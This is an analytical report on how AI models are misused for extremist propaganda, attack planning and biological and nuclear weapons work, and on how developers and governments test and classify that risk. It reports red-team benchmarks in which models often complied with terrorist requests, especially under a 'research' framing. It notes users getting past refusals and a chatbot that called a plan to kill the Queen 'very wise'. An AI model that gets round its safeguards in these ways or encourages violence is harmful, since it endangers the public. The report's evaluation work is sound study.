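Propaganda is the best-documented use. Europol reports that in 2025 terrorists and violent extremists used AI to create and edit images, audio and video, including deepfakes and memes. They also used chatbots to promote their ideologies and support recruitment. Much of the AI-made material was hateful but legal, since most AI tools refuse to produce illegal content, though some users got around these refusals. Europol gives no figures for these uses. Its report on 2024 also described propaganda and hate speech made with generative AI, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*.

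The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) finds little evidence that extremist material online has surged significantly, that extremists have become better at targeting new groups, or that AI-made propaganda has more appeal. In 2024 the Afghan branch of Islamic State attracted a lot of attention with an AI-generated newsreader, but such videos did not become standard practice. This is evidence against the more dramatic predictions, though researchers see much less of what people share in private than in public.

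There is less evidence about attacks. In October 2023 a British court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years in prison for treason after he went to the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot called Sarai that he believed killing her was his purpose, and it called the idea "very wise". Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, knew of no other case worldwide in which a chatbot seemed to have discussed an attack plan. Chail had poor mental health, and it is impossible to tell whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot's encouragement.

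A year after Hall's report, the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI played an operational part. Its director, Adam Hadley, reported the figure in an article summarised by WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). Hall counted conversations about attack plans, while Tech Against Terrorism may be counting a wider range of help, so the two figures don't establish a thirtyfold rise. Police and journalists have also learned to look for chatbot histories, which increases the count, just as more searching increases reports of abuse imagery.

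Some of these people may also have used AI only as they would once have used a search engine, in which case it would appear in the case file but make little difference to the attack. Questions typed into a chatbot could even help the police detect a plot, if the company keeps and checks its records. Europol describes a similar case in Belgium, where internet searches led to the detection of two young men who tried to make explosives to attack a public figure.

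### What models do when researchers ask

Researchers can also test directly whether a model will help a would-be terrorist. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark in which it sent 27 leading models nearly 2,500 requests based on real terrorist use cases. About a third of the answers were usable, and open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress.

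These results show that safeguards often fail, but they don't measure how much the answers would help an attacker. Tech Against Terrorism says the usable answers give "uplift", which strictly means how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare the answers with what an attacker could find through a search engine or in an old manual, or have people attempt harmless versions of the tasks with and without AI. The test also used single requests, so the one-third figure could understate what a persistent user might get from a model over a long conversation.

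Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reported that models gave usable answers more often when the tester claimed to be doing research. Developers face much the same problem as the police did with Sabir, because a scholar and an attacker can ask for the same document and give the same reason. If developers refuse everyone who mentions research, they will also turn away terrorism researchers.

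Hall also tried some chatbots, including ones that imitated terrorists and would promote terrorism. Their makers presented them as fun or satire. The chatbots' answers depended overwhelmingly on the question, and Hall noted that an imitation Osama bin Laden will also give a recipe for lemon sponge if asked. Such tests show what a chatbot can be led to write, but not whether lonely or angry people ask it such questions or believe the answers.

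### What experts expect

Hall's 2025 report sets out seven ways in which generative AI might contribute to terrorism:

- producing propaganda faster and in more languages
- inventing new kinds of propaganda
- radicalising people through chatbots
- helping with ordinary attacks
- enabling new kinds of attack
- evading content moderation
- spreading disinformation that divides society

These are mostly forecasts, and Hall gives reasons to doubt several of them. Groups that value their leaders' authentic words may not want a machine to write for them, and large amounts of synthetic propaganda could put readers off or make them suspect that real footage is fake. He calls the practical help that AI gives attackers an "open question" and expects any gains to be incremental and to matter most to people acting alone. Chatbots make mistakes, and a careful plotter may not want to send plans to a company's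 server, though using a model that runs on their own computer would remove that worry.

One of his forecasts is that prosecutions under section 58 may fall, because people who can ask a chatbot for instructions have less reason to keep a manual. An official who treated those prosecutions as a measure of interest in terrorism would then wrongly conclude that interest had fallen.

Some terrorism scholars are more sceptical. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, accepts that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. Broekaert and Clarke criticise the assumption that each new technology will transform terrorism. They also acknowledge that extremists built recruitment pipelines on social media before the platforms had moderation teams, so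 the assumption has sometimes helped analysts. *Technology evolves the tactics*, from the British security research centre CREST, suggests that AI's full effects may take years to observe.

The sceptics seem right about the evidence so far. But most of it covers 2025 or earlier, when models were weaker, so it is less useful for predicting the next few years.

### Does AI change recruitment or attacks?

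Attack statistics do not yet show how extremists use AI. EU countries reported 58 terrorist attacks in 2024 and 45 in 2025, including failed and foiled ones, while AI tools improved and spread. Most of the attacks and plots in 2025 involved people acting alone or in small groups, often with simple methods, most commonly stabbing. This suggests that AI has not made sophisticated attacks common so far.

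The yearly attack totals don't rule out a smaller effect. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of 45 a year, chance alone would produce totals from about 32 to 58 in 95% of years. Nobody could see the effect in those totals if AI were responsible for one attack in ten. Better policing could also hide an effect by stopping more plots, and arrests rose from 449 to 486.

Recruitment is even harder to measure. Extremist groups do not publish membership lists, and someone who joins after talking to a chatbot has usually also seen videos, met people online and had grievances. An experiment could compare AI-made propaganda with the older kind, but it could measure only effects milder than recruitment, such as whether people find a message convincing, because no ethics committee would approve an attempt to recruit participants into a terrorist group.

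Police files are probably the most promising source. Investigators often search suspects' phones and computers, so in every terrorism case they could record whether the suspect used AI, what for, and whether the suspect had already found the same information elsewhere. With 486 arrests a year in the EU, these records would soon show how common such use is, rather than just listing the cases that reached the newspapers. They would still miss people the police never catch and could not prove that AI caused an attack. But collecting them would require no new access to extremists, and governments could publish the totals without releasing anyone's messages.

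## Does AI help people make biological weapons?

AI probably gives some help to people who want to make biological weapons, but the public evidence does not show how much. People with AI do far better than people without it at biology tasks on a computer. The only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit, though it tested beginners using models from mid-2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now treats its best models as able to help someone make a known weapon, partly because it cannot rule this out.

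### Why researchers use stand-ins

Most uplift trials compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group complete a task and 15% of the AI group do, the uplift is five percentage points, or 1.5-fold.

Nobody can run this comparison on the task that matters, because making a biological weapon is a crime and the trial itself could start an outbreak. Researchers use substitutes, each with its own weakness:

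- **Written plans.** Participants describe how they would do the work, and experts grade the descriptions. A plan can look convincing on paper and fail in a laboratory.
- **Question tests.** These are cheap to repeat with every new model, but they measure what the model knows, not what a person could do with it.
- **Harmless organisms.** Participants do real laboratory work on something that cannot hurt them. A dangerous organism might be harder to handle.
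- **Separate steps.** Participants attempt individual parts of a process. Someone who manages each part with the equipment provided might still be unable to obtain that equipment or complete the whole process.

### The first trials, in 2024

RAND, an American research institute, asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some had a chatbot as well as the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the main uplift studies, lists the result as no significant uplift (*p* = 0.64). If the chatbots made no difference, there would still be a 64% chance of a gap between teams with and without them at least as large as the one RAND found.

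OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks, with and without GPT-4. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of 10, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

These studies were too small to show that AI gave no meaningful help, though people often cited them as evidence of that. With 15 teams, only a very large effect would stand out from the ordinary differences between teams. RAND's participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

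### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much better test, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants received only safety training and, before they were assigned to groups, four hours of training in how to use chatbots.

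The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. Almost everyone had expected more success and a larger gap.

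| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Prediction by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Despite the trial's size, so few people succeeded that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with AI hindering people slightly, making no difference or helping quite a lot, but probably not with a fivefold improvement.

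Some of the smaller results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them, though its members rarely finished.

But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it. The AI users' confidence in their chatbots fell over the eight weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

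### Was it the hands or the advice?

One popular explanation for the result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and cannot easily get from reading. If this lack were the main obstacle, better chatbots would not help beginners much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, cast doubt on this explanation. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a group that develops biological tests for AI models, they read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and join them. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people as requesting the right pieces, and only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used those instead. Only 29 people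 used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked.

On that count, 12 of 29 people (41%) succeeded at the practical part, rather than 12 of 56 (21%). The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, the models often gave wrong advice on this choice, and computers should be good at choosing DNA sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

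The trial was already out of date when Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Developers now release several major models in eight months, so by the time a laboratory trial is published, better models than the ones it tested will nearly always be available.

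### Computer tasks and question tests

Results on computer-based tasks look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems with possible relevance to weapons. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on most of the sets that had expert scores. The models, again from 2025, scored even better when they worked alone.

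*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, on three tasks that combine biology with programming. Every agent did better than the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running a script written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high correctly assembled DNA. If robots can do more of the lab work, a beginner's lack of manual skill may matter less. But assembling DNA is only a small part of making a weapon, and few beginners have access to such a robot.

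AI models' high scores on question tests have been a poor guide to what beginners can do with their help. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that in early 2025 o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The beginners in the Active Site trial had o3, and nearly all of them failed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on a similar virology test, while experts averaged 22%. The test can no longer show whether a model has reached expert level, because models passed that level long ago.

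Beginners may not be the right people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and breadth. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that experts will become dangerous with AI before beginners do, so trials on beginners would give a late warning. This seems right, but there are far more beginners than experts, so even a small chance of success for each could matter.

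### Results from late 2026

Anthropic's tests now focus on two thresholds. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It meets the harder one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic had five teams of three plan a catastrophic biological scenario with help from the model Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In another exercise, six biologists, each with a partner skilled in using AI, designed a defence for crops against an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders thought it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

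Anthropic called this exercise its strongest single sign that the model might be near CB-2. But six teams is a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take both top places one time in five, so the result is consistent with that idea but only weak evidence for it. No teams worked without AI, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it.

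Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each model. All three models count as CB-1.

Its newest model is Mythos 5.2, from November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which 16 participants worked on viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of them said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The 15 days cannot be compared with the earlier 40 to 95 because the tasks were different.

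Another developer, Reflection, compared its model Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Reflection sensibly asked whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models people can already use. But two models that give equal help could both be dangerous. If every developer compares its new model with the latest rival, each release could look harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

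Governments have published less detail. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, found that the models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported this finding a week after the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

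There is also some evidence from real use, as Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) wrote that the research could have supported the development of weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further, saying that the researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. Gounder's wording is safer because much legitimate research on disease would look the same in a chat log.

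### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic publishes a lot about its biological tests, which makes the gaps easier to see. Its reports give scores on some tests without the questions, and the conclusions of its expert panels with very little of what the experts saw. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI thought outsiders could clearly interpret only these results, because the tests' developers had usually published sample questions. The remaining tests are often closer to real misuse, so the public knows least about some of the most relevant evidence.

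Companies also remove material from their reports. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives three reasons for doing so: the material is commercially sensitive, it could help attackers, or the analysis is unfinished. The public version does not show which reason applies to each gap. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

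Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, but outside firms contribute to some of them. For Mythos 5, the consultancy Deloitte provided a panel of experts to probe the model, and the contractor Signature Science had helped develop some of the virology tasks. Anthropic names these firms but summarises the panel's findings itself. Reflection also worked with a contractor, Nemesys Insights, whose experts helped write the marking scheme. These firms know a lot about how well such trials work, and Signature Science (2026) reports that RAND interviewed one of them for a study of the methods. But they work for the developers, who probably decide what to publish.

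The developer also sets the pass marks. Anthropic considered a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. It passed the mark on the question test and missed it on a DNA-design test. These mixed results didn't affect the classification, because Anthropic would have classed the model as CB-1 anyway "without compelling evidence to the contrary". No published score would settle whether a model is CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but asked how much higher the scores would have had to be to change it. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised definition for new weapons among its policy changes.

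*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence thin. The conclusion depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a version of the model to test for other dangers, but disclosed no independent assessment of its biological abilities. The review points out that such an assessment is feasible, because SecureBio had examined non-public material behind an earlier Anthropic risk report and published its own conclusions.

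### How much of this is taboo?

Taboo explains less of the missing evidence about biological weapons than about abuse imagery, because developers can lawfully ask a model dangerous biology questions, hire experts to grade the answers and run trials with harmless organisms.

| What is missing | Main reasons | Is taboo the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with real weapons | Danger to the public, and the law | Only partly |
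| Test questions and full answers | They might help attackers, and future models might learn the answers | No |
| Details of safeguards | They might help attackers or competitors | No |
| Laboratory trials of the newest models | Cost and time | No |
| Embarrassing results, if companies withhold any | Reputation | Yes |

The law matters most in the first row, but a trial in which volunteers made a weapon would be too dangerous to allow even if it were legal. Safety also explains much of the secrecy about results, because an attacker could learn what to fix from a detailed account of where a model's plan failed. An advisory board of specialists considered such risks before it allowed Hong and colleagues to publish. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board, and one of these funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body for AI developers. Nothing suggests that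 the funders softened the findings, but the arrangement shows how hard it can be to separate safety from commercial interest.

Some secrecy improves the tests. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, kept the genetic sequences for two of Anthropic's tests unpublished, so models could not have seen them during training.

The effect of reputation is the hardest to judge. A company has a reason to hide evidence that its product could help terrorists. But a company that warns that its model is dangerous also advertises the model's abilities, and Anthropic published its five cases voluntarily. Reputation could therefore bias the public evidence in either direction, and outsiders could tell which only if someone independent also saw the unpublished results.

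### When a developer cannot rule out a risk

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Its own policy set out levels of protection. Under the basic level, ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected them from opportunistic theft. The next level, ASL-3, required stronger defences against misuse and security that could stop sophisticated criminals from stealing the model.

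A model needed the stricter ASL-3 protections if it reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that they also applied if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below that level. The rule thus put the burden of proof on those who thought the model was safe.

Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Opus 4 helps people acquire biological weapons, asked experts to probe the model, and gave it virology questions and long laboratory-planning tasks. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the results did not rule out a dangerous level of help. The company released the model with the stricter ASL-3 protections without having decided that it needed them, but did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

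Critics questioned how firm such rules are. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The company had not published a definition when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the earlier policy. A company that writes its own rules can adopt a cautious standard of proof but can change it later.

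The approach also blocks harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with filters meant to catch as much as possible so that it could launch sooner, and said it would make them more precise later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It still blocked virology and toxicology requests that could serve both good and bad ends. Biologists who work on those subjects can apply for vetted access to the less restricted Mythos models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

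Precaution can also reduce the evidence available. Anthropic says that once it has put the necessary protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable for a company with limited time, but the public may never learn whether the models Anthropic treats as dangerous really are, and other developers and governments have to make similar decisions without that information.

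### Was the danger assumed before anyone showed it?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that the scientific evidence at the time did not support "popular concerns" about AI and biological weapons. Governments and companies had already built tests, safety policies and draft laws around the danger. The paper called for more rigorous studies and a clearer account of how AI would increase the risk; it did not say that AI was safe.

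They were right about the evidence in December 2024, when the main public trials were small and found nothing significant. Since then, the evidence that AI helps people with the intellectual part of the work has become much stronger, but the evidence that it helps beginners in a laboratory is still weak. No public study has shown that AI has made a biological attack more likely. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that some scientists still think existing precautions are enough.

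People who favour acting early reply that waiting for proof could mean waiting for an epidemic. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that an unprotected model leads to an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, which would justify considerable inconvenience to biologists. But someone else could put the chance at one in a billion, for an average of one death every thousand years, and we can't tell from existing studies which guess is closer. Filters that delay medical research could also lead to deaths, and nobody has counted those.

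Trials can narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked people to estimate biological risks before and after they saw the Active Site results and one another's forecasts. Their estimates moved noticeably closer together. They also predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future trial found fivefold uplift. The Active Site trial probably ruled out an effect that large for beginners using mid-2025 models. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out whether that is still true, preferably with some trained biologists among the participants. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

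## When is secrecy justified?

Keeping a fact secret makes sense if publishing it would help attackers more than defenders, and if secrecy would keep it from the attackers. Nuclear weapon design probably meets these conditions better than anything to do with abuse imagery or extremism. When experts test an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, this is a good reason to hide the questions and answers, but a much weaker reason to hide whether the model passed. So far, Anthropic and the US government have mostly hidden both the test content and the results.

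### When true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is the standard account of information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. One type is a data hazard, which comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Another is an idea hazard, which comes from a general idea, even without such details. For example, once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, others know that the effort can succeed.

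Bostrom's third type, the attention hazard, is the hardest for critics of taboos to answer. An attacker has many ways to do harm and has to find a good one. Defenders who publicly discuss their worst weakness do part of that search for the attacker, even if every fact they mention is already public. So pointing out that information is already online is not a complete defence of publishing it.

But Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because they show an adversary which information is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom also has a category for taboo, the signalling hazard, in which serious academics avoid a topic because working on it would make them look like cranks, and society loses the research.

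Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to estimate how common or serious they are. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. His paper therefore gives no rule for deciding what to publish, but it suggests asking whether defenders or attackers would gain more. When a software company has repaired a flaw, publishing the details helps customers protect themselves. Nobody can repair a city's vulnerability to a nuclear explosion, so publishing a bomb design would help attackers almost exclusively.

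Whether secrecy is justified also depends on who already has the information. Countries with nuclear weapons would learn nothing from a published bomb design, and someone who cannot get plutonium or enriched uranium could do little with it. The design would mainly help a government or group that could get the material but didn't know how to build a bomb. There may be very few of these, but one could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

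This reasoning does not apply to abuse imagery. The harm to children, and some survivors' objections to any further use of their images, are reasons to restrict the images, but not test results.

### Secret from the moment it exists

Most information in the United States is public unless an official decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reverses this for certain information about nuclear weapons, called Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. This is the "born secret" doctrine. *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, traces the doctrine to 1946, when Congress transferred the nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian commission and kept the strict controls of the wartime bomb project.

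The government has applied the doctrine to people who used only public sources. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, describe John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976. The government classified his work. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and public material, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that nobody had disclosed these concepts together before. A judge temporarily blocked publication. Later that year a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

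A language model also combines scattered public facts. Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat a model's instructions for building a bomb as Restricted Data, even if the model learned only from public text. If a company runs the model on its own servers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret, but with an open-weight model, the weights might be secret. The prediction is based on a preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts.

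The Act punishes people who communicate or receive Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Safety testers don't intend injury, but the judge in 1979 seems to have inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the article. Zhang and Henderson add that this inference would be easier to draw about a developer that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models. A developer that never mentioned the risk would have a better defence, which gives developers a bad incentive to stay silent.

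Only the government can lawfully check some of the detailed answers a model gives about nuclear weapons. The developer's engineers cannot tell whether such an answer is right, because the information they would need to check it is classified. A government physicist who told them would be disclosing a secret, and if they sent the answer to an outside expert, they might be distributing Restricted Data without knowing it.

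### Testing Claude in secret

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether people could use them to develop weapons. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose what the specialists found.

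After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

Anthropic and the NNSA then had to check the classifier without sharing their secrets. The NNSA could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were correct. Anthropic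 then made corrections, and they repeated the process.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons, with no false alarms, and had labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Since its only errors were the 5.2% of weapons questions it missed, and these were 3.8% of all the prompts, about 73% of the prompts were weapons questions (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A test with 300 prompts would have had only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

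That matters because real users rarely ask how to build a bomb. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 20 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20, but at a false-alarm rate of 3.6% it would also flag about 3,600 harmless ones. The true rate may be much lower, but the test was too small to show it.

The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, though Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations.

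The secrecy itself creates a larger uncertainty. The NNSA could share only signs that were not too sensitive for Anthropic's staff to see. If some of the most telling signs stayed classified, the classifier may miss the conversations that matter most. The published accuracy would not reflect those misses, because Anthropic built the test from examples the NNSA was willing to share.

### Government testing in 2026

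Before Anthropic built the classifier, US agencies had agreed on who would test what. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Department of Commerce put the Energy Department in charge of all tests of AI models for nuclear risks, including unclassified tests. Commerce would lead negotiations with companies for access to their models. But Commerce staff could learn the classified results only if they had security clearance and a need to know, so some officials who negotiated access for a test might never learn its results.

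An unrelated dispute can also disrupt such an arrangement. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The dispute was about whether the military could use Claude without restrictions. A week later the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). It is unclear what happened to the nuclear tests. In July, Anthropic gave three examples of outside organisations that had tested its models: the UK AI Security Institute, METR, and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The list, which was not meant to be complete, did not include the NNSA.

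Other developers also work with the nuclear laboratories. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes how the laboratory runs such models on a classified supercomputer and has built relationships with OpenAI and Nvidia. This gives the government somewhere to test more models, but using a model for weapons research does not show what a stranger could learn from it. Anthropic promised to share its approach to the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, so that other companies could copy it. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* cites information hazards and attention hazards as reasons to publish material only after expert review. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out which companies have adopted the method.

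Secrecy now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has a key role. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies take part. A list of those companies is much less obviously useful to an attacker than a bomb design. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and companies were also working on secret safety measures.

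### A verdict without its evidence

In the summer of 2026, the public heard two accounts of the result of a secret test in which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tried Anthropic's Mythos model on government computer systems. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gives a milder account from an anonymous official, who said the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

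The two accounts call for different policies. If the model only found weaknesses, the government should hurry to repair them. If it broke into nearly every classified system within hours, the case for keeping it away from the public is much stronger. The details of the weaknesses had to stay secret until someone had fixed them, but the government could have said which account was right without revealing those details.

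That same month the administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company temporarily disabled them for everyone. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that, according to Anthropic, the government had cited "unspecified national security concerns". More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the order, writing in a letter quoted by the Associated Press that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The government may have had a good answer, but outsiders had not seen it and so could not judge it.

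How much outsiders should trust a secret verdict depends on how often the agency is wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would meaningfully help someone build a weapon, and that the agency correctly clears 95% of safe models. If it also mistakenly clears 5% of dangerous models, a clean verdict lowers the chance that this model is dangerous to about 1%. If it clears half of them, the chance falls only to about 12%. Outsiders can't tell which error rate is closer to the real one, because the agency's past mistakes are secret too.

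Outsiders did not even learn the overall conclusion of the NNSA's tests of Claude for nuclear risks. They know which models the agency tested first, and that it thought a monitoring tool was worth building. Claude may have given some worrying answers, or the tool may have been only a precaution.

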